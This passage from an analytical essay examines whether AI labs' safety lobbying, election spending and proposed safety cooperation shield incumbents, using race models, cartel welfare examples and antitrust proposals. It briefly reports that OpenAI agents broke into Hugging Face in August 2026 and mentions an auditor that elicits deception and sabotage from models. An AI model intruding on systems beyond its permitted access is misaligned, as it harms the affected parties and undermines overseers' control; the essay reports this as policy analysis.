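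On the same day, OpenAI published an essay by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. They called for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, with the limits rising only as safeguards prove effective. Parekh points out that they named no government role, no waiting period and no means of enforcement. For competition, this may be the more worrying of the two proposals, because shared limits without government backing would have to rest on an agreement among the labs, and section 1 of the Sherman Act restricts agreements among competitors.

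### Where the money went

The labs' spending on lobbying has grown quickly from a low base. In federal disclosures, OpenAI reported $260,000 for 2023 and $1.76 million for 2024, while Anthropic reported $280,000 and $720,000. Each reported about $3 million for 2025. Meta spent roughly $24 million in 2024, about 14 times as much as OpenAI, although Meta's total covers all its lobbying, including on children's safety and taxes.

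Election spending is much more revealing than these disclosures, because the committees spending the money announce their aims. Two rival super PAC networks dominated AI-related spending in the 2026 midterms.

Leading the Future, the $100 million network that Andreessen Horowitz helped launch in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Moore (2025) reported in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* that other leading industry figures had also contributed. Stan (2026) says in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each and that Brockman and his wife were also among the biggest donors. Hashim and Irwin (2026) say in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, helped found the network.

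This alliance is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI labs want regulation to protect them from competitors. In 2023 Andreessen wrote that some AI chief executives wanted a government-protected cartel. Two years later, he and OpenAI's president were funding the same campaign against regulation, even though OpenAI's chief executive had asked the Senate to require licences. Either Andreessen no longer believed OpenAI wanted protection from competitors, or he thought their shared interest in weaker rules mattered more.

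The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) lists the network's priorities as more openness from AI companies, export controls on chips, rules for the most serious risks, and opposition to preemption without a strong federal standard. Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's non-profit arm, Public First Action, in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. When announcing the second gift, Anthropic (2026) said that neither could be used to influence a candidate's election. That restriction has limited effect, because money for education and policy work frees other donations for campaigns. In June, when Anthropic had contributed only its first $20 million, Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*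 (2026). Baeza Garcia's *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026) reports that Amodei separately gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that supports AI regulation.

The two sides fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, analysed federal election records and found that the networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, $21.3 million of it on Bores alone. Leading the Future, which OpenAI's president funded and its policy chief had helped to create, spent more than $8 million against him, even though OpenAI had welcomed the RAISE Act when Hochul signed it. A state legislator thinking about writing a similar law would probably pay more attention to the spending against Bores than to OpenAI's welcome of the act.

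Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation". After that, Leading the Future faded. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) had reported that the network planned to spend $125 million during the year, but by mid-October it had spent $28.4 million since its launch, and it received no new donations in the third quarter. Hashim and Irwin report that Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after protests from OpenAI's staff, and that $200,000 of the network's money went to a congressman sponsoring an AI Kill Switch Act. In the general election, the network mostly backed candidates in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, for a Republican who lost South Carolina's Senate election.

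AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats, according to a count by the writer Molly White that Stan cites. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that most of the money AI and cryptocurrency groups put into competitive races went to losers. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) gives a total of more than $180 million, because it counts what AI companies, executives and investors gave to political groups before the election, whether or not the groups had spent it. Anthropic's money and that of OpenAI's president supported opposite policies. This division matters more to whether the labs lobbied to keep out competitors than the Center's account of one industry buying influence. Meta set up its own super PACs in 2025 to support state candidates friendly to the AI industry.

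### What researchers have found about AI lobbying

The main systematic study is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), for which Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry might capture regulation in the United States. Fifteen experts mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems politicians think about. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten the industry's influence on academics, and nine its control over information.

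Their experts worried mostly that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others. Sacks and Andreessen fear nearly the opposite. Both sides use the word "capture", so a reader who sees it in a headline may not know whether the writer thinks the rules will be too strong or too weak.

Seventeen interviews can show which kinds of influence experts have noticed, but not how often each one works. The interviews also took place before the fights over SB 53, preemption and the midterms. A stronger study would compare successive drafts of several bills with the companies' comments on them and count how many of each company's requests legislators accepted. It could start with the European documents that TIME obtained, the 2024 letters on SB 1047 and the leaked October draft.

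### How each position scores

The table compares the main positions with the three motives: wanting protection from competitors, sincerely wanting to reduce danger, and wanting less regulation. The last column is a judgment about which motive fits best.

| Position | Who would bear the cost | Are new or small developers exempt? | Is the duty binding? | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023: license powerful models | Developers above a capability level | Small ones | Yes | Moat or sincere |
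| OpenAI and Google, 2022–23: lighter EU duties for model makers | Companies that apply the models | All model makers gain | Weakens a binding duty | Less regulation |
| OpenAI, Google and Meta, 2024: objections to SB 1047 | No developer | All | No | Less regulation |
| Anthropic, 2024: amend SB 1047, then cautious support | Developers of $100 million models | Below that cost | Yes, mostly after harm | Sincere or less regulation |
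| Google and Meta, 2025: ban state AI laws | No developer | All | No | Less regulation |
| Anthropic, 2025: SB 53 | Mostly developers with over $500 million in revenue | Largely | Yes | Sincere or moat |
| OpenAI, 2026: Illinois liability shield | People harmed by AI | Small ones get no shield | Only to publish reports | Less regulation or moat |
| Anthropic, June 2026: framework | Developers above compute and money thresholds | Yes, unless they spend over $1 billion on research | Yes | Sincere or moat |
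| Anthropic, October 2026: draft bill | Frontier developers, lightly | Unclear | Yes, but hard to enforce | Less regulation or a sincere compromise |
| Amodei, November 2026: waiting period and power to block training | Developers of the strongest models | Depends on the thresholds | Yes | Sincere or moat |

The moat explanation appears in half of the rows, but it is never the only good one. It fits best where a lab that was leading at the time backed government approval, as OpenAI did in 2023 and Anthropic did in 2026. Two cases are weak evidence of a pattern, and OpenAI later departed from it by opposing approval in 2025, when it was still very strong. The pattern also can't distinguish self-interest from fear, because the lab with the most advanced model usually sees new dangers first.

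Sincerity explains more of Anthropic's record than of any other company's. The most persuasive evidence is its opposition to the liability shield and to the ban on state laws, since both measures would have saved it money and neither would have excluded a rival. Sincerity is least convincing as an explanation for the gap between the October draft and what Anthropic said in public before and after. Almost everything on record for Google and Meta fits the simplest explanation, that they want fewer rules. xAI's record is too short to judge. Musk supported SB 1047 and endorsed the September call for a slowdown, but xAI sued California at the end of 2025 to block a law that makes developers disclose what data they train on.

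## What if a rule both protects incumbents and reduces danger?

Such a rule can still be worth having, even if the firms that lobbied for it only wanted protection. In 1966 Congress amended the federal coal safety law to bring small mines under the rules for large ones. Many small mines closed, which suited the large operators, but the change probably also saved miners' lives. Whether it was worthwhile did not depend on the large operators' motives. Similarly, a lab that sincerely fears a catastrophe could support a bad rule, such as one that restricts harmless models or drives customers to careless developers abroad.

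### When a cartel does some good

Suppose each unit of a product costs 40 to make and does 20 of harm to people who neither make nor buy it. If firms sell Q units in total, the price is P = 100 − Q. Competing firms ignore the harm and expand until the price falls to 40, so they sell 60 units. A cartel earns the most by selling 30 units at 70. The best output for society is 40 units, where the price equals the cost plus the harm.

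| Harm of 20 per unit | Units | Price | Customers' gain | Profit or tax | Harm to outsiders | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 60 | 40 | 1,800 | 0 | 1,200 | 600 |
| Cartel | 30 | 70 | 450 | 900 | 600 | 750 |
| Best output | 40 | 60 | 800 | 800 | 800 | 800 |

The cartel beats competition here, although its members care only about money. If the harm is 10 per unit, competition is worth 1,200 and the cartel 1,050, so the cartel does damage even if its members sincerely want to protect the public. The two are equal when the harm is 15. (An American court would not make this comparison, because it refuses to weigh safety against competition.)

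Even at a harm of 20, a cartel is a poor way to protect outsiders. Customers lose 1,350, of which the cartel keeps 900, and it doesn't have to spend that money on safety. A tax of 20 per unit on competing firms would bring output to the best level and raise 800 for the government.

A cartel also cuts whatever is profitable to cut, whether or not it is dangerous. Suppose the same firms sell a second product that has the same cost and demand but causes no harm. A cartel would halve the output of both, and total welfare would fall from 2,400 to 2,100. Limiting only the harmful product to 40 units would raise welfare to 2,600. Colluding AI labs might similarly delay an expensive, harmless improvement in office software and release a cheap, dangerous improvement on schedule.

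Safety rules can also do damage in an industry that already restricts its output. If the government charges the cartel in the table 20 per unit, the cartel cuts its output from 30 to 20, and total welfare falls from 750 to 600. The economist James Buchanan made this argument in 1969, and Oates and Strassmann replied in 1984 that the gains from less pollution would probably far exceed such losses.

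Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan (2013), in *Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics*, tested the two views on the American cement industry, which is concentrated and polluting, and their results favoured Buchanan. *Can market based regulation reduce greenhouse gas emissions?*, a Microeconomic Insights summary of the later published version, reports that when each ton of carbon did $45 of damage, the best tax was only $5 a ton in coastal markets and $15 inland. Coastal customers could switch to foreign cement that escaped the tax, much as AI customers could switch to foreign models. But Buchanan's argument weakens as the harm grows. In the example, even the cartel produces too much once the harm exceeds 30 per unit, and a catastrophe caused by AI could do far more damage than that.

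### Models of the race

The example ties harm to sales, but the danger from AI may depend more on how hastily the labs build it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known model of such haste. In the model, n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team, where e measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

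Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Beating a rival is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

s = μ/(en)

If μ is at least the level of enmity, e, multiplied by the number of teams, n, teams take full precautions. When μ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. Halving e lowers the chance to zero with two teams and 60 percent with five.

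Extra teams can reduce danger. If each team knows only its own skill, the less skilled teams take the most risk, and they are less likely to win when more teams compete. When skill matters much more than corner-cutting (μ = 6, e = 0.5), going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 2 percent to 0.5 percent.

Knowing more about rivals can raise the danger. In Armstrong's model, with two teams and μ and e set to 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if everyone's skill becomes public. Fudenberg and Koh concluded that faster news of a rival's progress can instead help firms hold back. The firms in their model can respond to each other over time, whereas Armstrong's teams choose only once. The labs' situation is closer to a repeated game, at least until one lab gains a lead that the others can't close.

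In most of the more recent models, crowded races are riskier. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide their resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses people at a wide range of tasks. In their model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Each firm would suffer from a rival's catastrophe even if it stopped racing, so it may as well try to win.

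Firms in this model may want common rules purely out of self-interest, and the rules can still make everyone safer. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that policy might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, which critics would call incumbent protection. But the model's results also support a government-backed project that puts safety before speed. Such a project would add a competitor but could still reduce the danger, because private firms would respond by being more careful.

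In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. Gan also describes a way to slow the race without a cartel. If every lab published its findings about capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. But in practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

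Competition can also make firms too cautious. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms that can release a product now or test it first. The first to release wins a larger market share, so both may release too early. But a release also shows whether the technology is safe, so each firm may wait for the other to release first, and a useful product may arrive late.

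Choi and colleagues also work out that a monopolist would choose the right time to release when the share of the harm it pays for equals its profit as a share of the combined gain to itself and its customers. If customers gain twice as much as the firm earns in profit, the firm should pay for a third of the harm. If it paid for all of the harm, it would wait too long.

These models assume that developers respond to incentives in a calculated way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people actually behave in such a race. In the game, whose rules *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) sets out, a safe move takes a player one step forward at a cost, while an unsafe move takes them one and a half steps but raises the risk of a setback. The experiment found that players who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose unsafe moves, and that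 players also reacted to their opponents' latest moves. A rule that widened the leader's advantage might therefore make followers more reckless, unless it bound them too. But a game is only weak evidence about how companies with boards, lawyers and reputations would behave.

### How a weak safety rule can backfire

A safety rule can reduce safety even if everyone follows it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a lab that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as in hospitals. Each can invest in performance and in safety, and they share the revenue. The government can set a minimum safety level for the lab's model, the specialist's finished product, or both.

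In their simplest example, each unit of safety brings in 1 of revenue, which the firms split equally, and a firm that adds x units of safety pays x². With no rule, each firm adds 0.25, so the product reaches 0.5. Suppose the law then requires the product to reach 0.45, but holds only the specialist responsible. The lab can stop spending on safety, because the specialist has to bring the product up to the minimum alone. The lab saves 0.0625 in costs and loses only 0.025 in revenue. The specialist does no more than the law requires, so the product is less safe than it was without the law. Any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect.

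Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum backfires in this way across a broad class of cases in which both firms would have invested in safety and performance anyway. Stronger rules on both firms do much better. If the law requires 0.5 from the lab and 1 from the finished product, safety doubles, and each firm's earnings from safety rise from 0.1875 to 0.25. Both firms would have gained by investing more together, but neither could trust the other to do its part. Higher profits alone therefore don't show that a safety law is bad.

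OpenAI and Google lobbied in Europe for the strictest duties to fall on companies that apply AI models, which is the arrangement that can backfire according to this result. However, the theoretical model has only one lab. A hospital supplier that could choose among several labs might reject an AI model that left it with all the safety work.

### The danger of having few developers

A rule that makes every lab more careful can still create danger if it leaves very few labs. Choi and colleagues warn that if banks or hospitals rely on a small number of AI systems, one flaw could disrupt many of them at once. Suppose ten hospitals each use an AI system that has a 1 percent chance of failing on a given day. If the systems fail independently, two or more hospitals lose service on about 0.4 percent of days, and all ten almost never do. If the hospitals share one system, all ten lose service on 1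 percent of days, and none can take patients from the others.

Some dangers grow with the number of developers instead. If each lab has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster that harms everyone, the chance that at least one does so is about 6 percent with three labs and 18 percent with ten. A rule that removed seven labs would reduce this danger but make failures common to all labs more likely. Having many labs also protects less against those failures if they all build their models in the same way. Choi and colleagues find that similar technologies also make a premature release more likely.

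Concentrated power is a danger even if the AI never malfunctions. A company with sole control of the most capable models could decide which businesses could use them and on what terms. A government that depended on those models for its defence would find it hard to punish the company.

Outside scrutiny would suffer too. OpenAI and Anthropic could test each other's models in 2025 because they were separate companies. Jan Leike, a safety researcher who resigned from OpenAI, went on to lead alignment work at Anthropic. If there were only one lab, a critic like Leike might have to choose between keeping quiet and leaving the field. On the other hand, a regulator could inspect fewer labs more closely. With twenty expert inspectors, it could send ten to each of two labs, but only one to each of twenty.

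### Does competition make AI safer?

Rinehart argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (2026) that the pressure to release new models has pushed labs to build better safety tools. One is Petri, an AI auditor that puts a model through realistic situations and tries to draw out deception, sabotage and other misbehaviour, which a second model then scores. Misbehaviour by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google fell substantially during 2025, even as the models became more capable, though Rinehart makes an exception of xAI. The EU's competition chief also thinks competition reduces risk.

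The scores show that labs can improve safety while they compete, but not that competition caused the improvement. Rinehart also concedes that the trend may not last as models become more capable. In August 2026, agents from OpenAI, one of the labs whose scores had improved, broke into Hugging Face.

Those who think competition drives the danger point to harms to third parties. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many harms fall on them, and that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to faster rivals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) contrasts AI with medicines, where companies need approval before they can sell, and doctors and patients prefer products with a proven record. AI customers, it says, struggle to judge safety and may care more about performance. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) takes a middle position, expecting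 a race to the bottom without common standards but arguing that a market could reward firms that exceed them.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether customers can see the danger and suffer from it. A coding agent that deletes its users' files will lose customers, so competition should reduce that fault. A model that helps someone make a pathogen harms people who never bought it, so competition does little to prevent that harm. Both sides could therefore be right about different dangers. One test would be whether labs have improved their protection against biological misuse as quickly as they have fixed the faults that users complain about.

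The danger also depends on how much a lab gains by being first. If being first were worth half as much in Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe with three labs would fall from 75 to 49 percent. Open models have recently caught up with the best closed ones within months, which suggests that a lead is not worth much risk. But a lab whose AI could do most of its research might never lose its lead, and would then have much more reason to cut corners on safety.

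A rule's effect on safety also depends on which developers it removes. Closing small coal mines probably saved lives because small mines were more dangerous than large ones. Some cheap open models refuse almost no harmful requests, and a rule that kept the most capable of these off the market might also save lives. Removing a careful challenger would reduce competition without making anyone safer.

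The size of the danger decided the result in the cartel example, and it is the hardest fact to establish. Gan's main scenario has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, while the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give medians of 5 to 10 percent for AI risk more generally. Nobody has produced a comparable estimate of what people would lose if better medicines, software and other benefits of AI arrived later. Without one, nobody can say whether the harm from AI is above or below the threshold equivalent to 15 per unit in the cartel example.

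## What safeguards would keep safety cooperation from becoming a cartel?

Safeguards can limit the damage to competition if the labs have exaggerated AI's danger or are using it as an excuse, though they can't settle how dangerous AI is. Safety cooperation can harm competition in three ways: rivals hold back together, a group shuts out non-members, or firms persuade government to exclude their competitors. Most safeguards block only one or two of these. Some also work against one another, so a safety group can't adopt them all at full strength.

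### Limits on what labs may agree

Limiting an agreement to a named hazard makes it harder for rivals to collude, because they still have to compete on everything else. How well the limit works depends on how the hazard is defined. Felstead's 2025 proposal would allow joint pauses in response to "newly identified model vulnerabilities or emergent capabilities". Nearly every large new model has some ability that its developer didn't plan, so labs could cite "emergent capabilities" to delay almost anything. In March 2026 Felstead narrowed the phrase to "emergent dangerous capabilities", which is better as long as someone other than the labs decides what is dangerous.

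A narrow list leaves out dangers that nobody has foreseen. Labs could add a new hazard by publishing an amendment that sets out the evidence, which would be safer than starting with a vague definition.

Minimum standards that members may exceed protect against collusion like the German carmakers', in which companies agree not to outdo one another. A lab that tests more thoroughly than the standard requires can advertise that it does. Hua and Belfield, whose 2021 paper examines fourteen kinds of AI cooperation under EU law, say that a standard raises less concern if members remain free to develop alternatives. But a minimum standard can still shut out non-members if it suits only one company's methods. Hua and Belfield give the example of a record-keeping standard that accepts only one brand of auditing software, although others perform just as well.

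Writing a joint pause as a minimum standard does little to make it safe for competition. A rule that labs must wait "at least 60 days" also limits how fast they can move, and a lab can exceed the standard only by going slower.

### Who may join, and what may they learn?

Opening membership to any company that meets published criteria protects outsiders from exclusion. Hua and Belfield argue that if passing an audit gives a company a significant advantage, every AI company should be able to apply for one. The admission rules should be objective, definite and the same for everyone. Even such rules can exclude small firms, as the Frontier Model Forum's three-year funding commitment probably does. A fee of 0.01 percent of revenue would be fairer, since a company that takes in $20 billion would pay $2 million and one that takes in $50 million would pay $5,000.

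Open membership can make collusion worse, though, because as more developers join, fewer remain outside to compete with the members. Hua and Belfield think monitoring among rivals is easier to justify under EU law if some competitors stay out of the scheme, but a safety group usually wants every developer to join. Open membership therefore needs strict limits on what members may agree to.

Admitting more members can also spread dangerous information. Suppose a group holds instructions for getting an AI model to help design a pathogen, and each member has a 1 percent chance of leaking them in a given year. With six members, the chance of at least one leak is about 6 percent a year, but with 60 members it is about 45 percent. Someone might set up a company just to obtain the instructions. But if the group admits only a few large labs, everyone else's models stay vulnerable.

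A group could reduce this conflict by separating membership from access to secrets. Any developer could submit a model to a testing body, which would try the secret instructions on it and report whether it failed and how to repair it. Developers would have to meet a published security standard to see the instructions themselves, but their size and business model would not matter. A small developer could qualify by renting a secure facility instead of building one.

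This would base a developer's access on how carefully it keeps secrets rather than on its size, but it would not remove the conflict entirely. A developer that submitted many slightly different models might work out what the testers were trying. The group could usually publish more once developers had repaired their models, but nobody can repair every downloaded copy of an open-weight model, so some secrets might never become safe to publish.

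### Who votes?

Balanced voting gives open-weight developers, customers and independent experts enough votes to stop the largest labs from writing a standard that excludes rivals. A group can lose that balance in one evening, as happened when the steel makers brought in 230 recruits to vote. A safety group could prevent a repeat by giving each company a single vote to share with its subsidiaries and agents, and by letting new members vote only after several months.

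Thomas wants Congress to turn the Frontier Model Forum into a supervised regulator, with a board that has a seat for every member company and adds independent directors. The model is FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator, where independent directors must form a majority. Thomas expects perhaps a dozen AI companies to join. If twelve did, an independent majority would require at least thirteen independent directors, bringing the board to at least 25 members, which is large for such a small industry.

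Outsiders have interests too. An open-weight developer has a commercial reason to vote against any limit on open release, even a good one, and a professor may hope for a grant from a lab. If every category of member had a veto, the group might never agree on anything. A better rule might require a majority of the whole board and a majority of the independent directors, so that neither the labs nor their competitors could decide alone. This would still be slow, so in an emergency the independent directors could adopt a rule that lapsed after 30 days unless the full board confirmed it.

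### An administrator between the rivals

Labs can give test results, computing reports and release plans to an independent administrator rather than to each other. The administrator can check whether each lab is keeping its promises without showing rivals how strong its next product is. This makes collusion harder because rivals lose much of the information they need to coordinate. Hua and Belfield recommend an outside monitor above all for reports of computing power, since these reveal so much about costs. They also recommend that labs send plans for risky releases to an outside body that applies published criteria.

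Under their proposal, competitors would receive only "sanitized" data, meaning data that is combined or anonymous. This may not hide much in a small group. If two labs have 30,000 and 50,000 chips in use and the administrator publishes the total of 80,000, each can subtract its own figure to learn the other's. With four labs, each learns only the total for the other three, but a sudden jump may still expose a lab that has just opened a data centre.

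An administrator can also help to run a cartel. The European Commission held the Swiss consultancy AC-Treuhand responsible for helping sellers of organic peroxides collude, even though it didn't sell them itself, and an EU court upheld the decision in 2008. An administrator that relies on the labs for its income has a reason to do what they want. The labs could pay for the administrator through a compulsory fee, and government could choose its head for a fixed term.

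Staffing is harder. Thomas proposes that labs lend employees to the committees that write audit rules, because few other people know the subject as well. Hua and Belfield warn that staff on loan to a competitor will probably reveal more than they should, even under strict contracts. The administrator might do better to hire experts permanently and bar them from returning to a lab for a year after they leave, though it would have to pay them well. The administrator would also hold several labs' secrets in one place, which would attract spies.

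An administrator would also need government penalties behind it, which Karpf finds missing from Anthropic's arrangement with outside evaluators.

### How publishing prices made concrete more expensive

Publishing everything may not be the safest policy. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority, the Competition Council, tried something close to it in the market for ready-mixed concrete. Sellers posted list prices but gave customers confidential discounts, typically of more than a quarter. The Council thought that builders would shop around if they knew what others were paying, so it began publishing the prices that individual plants charged for two grades of concrete in three regions.

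Average prices of the two grades instead rose by 15 to 20 percent within a year, while general inflation was 1 to 2 percent, according to *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997). The change was clearest around Aarhus, the country's second-largest city. The Council released its first figures in April 1994, and by July prices there had risen by 20 to 25 percent. Sellers' prices had earlier differed from the average by as much as 30 percent, but they ended up within 2 to 4 percent of it, and the biggest discounts disappeared.

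Once discounts were published, rivals could see them, so sellers had much less reason to offer them. The concrete market suited this kind of restraint. Concrete can travel by lorry for only about two hours after mixing, so usually fewer than five plants could serve a given customer, and the same sellers competed year after year.

Albaek and colleagues considered other explanations. Construction was recovering from a recession, but the plants had plenty of spare capacity. In 1987 they produced over 50 percent more concrete than in 1994 while using only about 41 percent of their capacity. Wages hardly moved, and cement became cheaper. The study's main weakness is its lack of prices from before January 1994 and from regions where the Council published nothing. Even so, the timing and the disappearance of the discounts make collusion, probably tacit, the most convincing explanation. The Council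 stopped publishing in 1996.

The sellers' trade association could hardly have replaced the Council, which supplied figures that every seller could trust. Albaek and colleagues point out that members who give secret discounts have a reason to lie about them, and that the authority would probably have objected to the industry collecting prices itself. A government that verified and published each AI lab's computing use would help the labs in a similar way, by giving them reliable figures on their rivals.

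AI models differ from one another more than loads of concrete do, so the effect might be weaker in AI. Labs also already publish many of their prices. The closest equivalents to the Danish discounts are private deals with large customers, planned release dates and the size of current training runs.

### What should the public see?

Public terms and minutes help expose side deals like the detergent makers' agreement on prices. They also let excluded developers learn why they lost a vote. But rivals can read anything the group publishes, so it has to decide item by item what to make public.

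| Information | Publish? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who has promised what, and for how long | Yes, at once | Outsiders can check the limits of the agreement |
| Minutes and votes | Yes, without dangerous details | Shows who argued for a rule that hurts a rival |
| Results of hazard tests | In outline, after release | Customers can compare safety |
| Release dates and unreleased models' general scores | No | Rivals could time their own products |
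| Each lab's computing use | No, or only after a long delay | Rivals could see costs and plans |
| Prices charged to particular customers | No | The Danish problem |

The Danish figures were usually about three months old when they appeared, so a short delay before publication isn't enough. Minutes won't record collusion that happens over dinner, and they may make honest engineers less willing to admit mistakes. A group could publish its decisions immediately but keep the details of accidents confidential for a time.

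### Officials in the room

A government official who attends the labs' meetings can stop a conversation about prices and ask why a proposed rule is so broad, which makes both collusion and exclusion riskier for the labs. But the official's presence does not make an illegal agreement legal. In a 1940 case about oil companies, the Supreme Court said that officials' knowledge and tacit approval of a scheme would not have given the companies immunity.

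Officials can also end up protecting incumbents. On 4 August 2026 the White House discussed a framework for reviewing new models with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that there was no plan to publish the details. According to Fortune (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, and a June order allows the government to classify the process for making that decision. Smaller and open-source labs feared that customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval. The White House had a security reason for some of the secrecy, but it could have invited a few small developers and published the parts of the framework that don't help attackers.

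### Expiry dates and market reviews

Labs can start with an honest safety agreement and keep it because it has become profitable. An expiry date forces them to justify it again. Before any renewal, an independent reviewer could check what has happened to prices, research spending and entry by new firms. The reviewer should start collecting data before the agreement takes effect. Albaek and colleagues lacked such data in the Danish study, so they could not compare prices before and after publication. The Council had some earlier figures but would not share them.

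Renewal can become automatic, especially if the reviewer relies on the labs to interpret the data. The labs should therefore have to justify renewal, and the agreement should end unless the reviewer finds a good reason to continue it.

A known end date also weakens the agreement while it lasts. If a pause ends on 30 June, a lab that expects everyone to race in July has less to lose by cheating in June. This undermines a sincere pact as much as a cartel. A very short agreement may also discourage spending on the equipment and staff needed to verify it. A one-year term, with a review after nine months, might be a reasonable compromise in an industry where models become outdated so quickly.

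### Do the labs need an exemption?

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust specialists a version of this question and published their answers on 17 November 2026. Most resisted a formal exemption, and many welcomed guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC. One would rely on regulation instead, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the incentive to keep their models safe. Another preferred guidance to a statute because agencies can withdraw it more easily when it goes out of date. At least one would accept an exemption for explicit coordination.

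The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the panel, wrote the question and quoted the answers without names, so the result is not a survey of the profession. But the panel's reluctance to support an exemption for business is more interesting because one might expect a business lobby's panel to favor one.

The two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. Abbott notes in a comment for the Mercatus Center that the agencies opened an inquiry into replacing them on 23 February 2026, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that they were still working on the update in July. The old guidelines contained "safety zones" for groups with no more than 20 percent of a market. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, wants the agencies to restore that limit, with a higher one of 25 percent for joint research. Felstead observes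 that such limits would probably not help frontier labs, whose market shares are too large. But they could help small developers share the cost of testing, which would make safety rules less of a barrier to them.

A lab can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which says whether the department intends to challenge a particular plan. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing options leave more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. The labs' conduct supports this. Bloomberg reported in April that three American companies were sharing information about distillation, though Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* later complained that American companies were not working together against it.

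Proposals for going further differ mainly in how much law they would change.

| Proposal | Change in law | Main protection against abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Hanley and Rao | No exemption | A structure for safety talks until Washington has better leadership |
| Hua and Belfield | None | Independent auditor, open standards, little data shared |
| Felstead | Guidance, or narrow changes to existing statutes | Specific triggers, time limits and review |
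| Thomas | A new statute and agency | Government approves the industry's rules and can overturn its decisions |

Hua and Belfield's approach works well for testing and standards, where labs rarely need to restrict one another. It is much less useful for a joint pause, which labs would struggle to defend under EU law.

Felstead would amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which already keeps joint research from being treated as automatically illegal. Partners who notify the government of their project can also limit any damages to the actual loss rather than triple that amount. The Act excludes agreements that restrict output, but Felstead would allow them for safety if they came from a "transparent, time-limited, and reviewable process". That may not be enough, because the Act tells courts to consider factors "affecting competition". A court could find that a pause is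 not automatically illegal and still refuse to consider the lives it might save, so Congress would have to tell courts explicitly to consider safety.

A separate draft bill from the Law Reform Institute would exempt only the exchange of information and assistance about frontier risks. The agencies could still ask a court to stop conduct that harmed competition. This exemption is easier to defend than a general waiver because it covers the labs' strongest case for cooperating and still lets them compete.

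Thomas's supervised body would have real power over a lab that refused to cooperate, but FINRA's history shows that members may collude for years under a regulator they help to run. In 1994 economists noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market avoided quoting many leading shares in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit on each trade high. FINRA's predecessor was supposed to supervise them. The scandal led the Securities and Exchange Commission, the government agency above it, to require more varied boards with seats for the public. Thomas treats this as a lesson that an AI body could adopt from the start.

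### When government writes the rule

Guarding against regulatory capture requires different safeguards, because firms may lawfully lobby together for a law that hurts their rivals.

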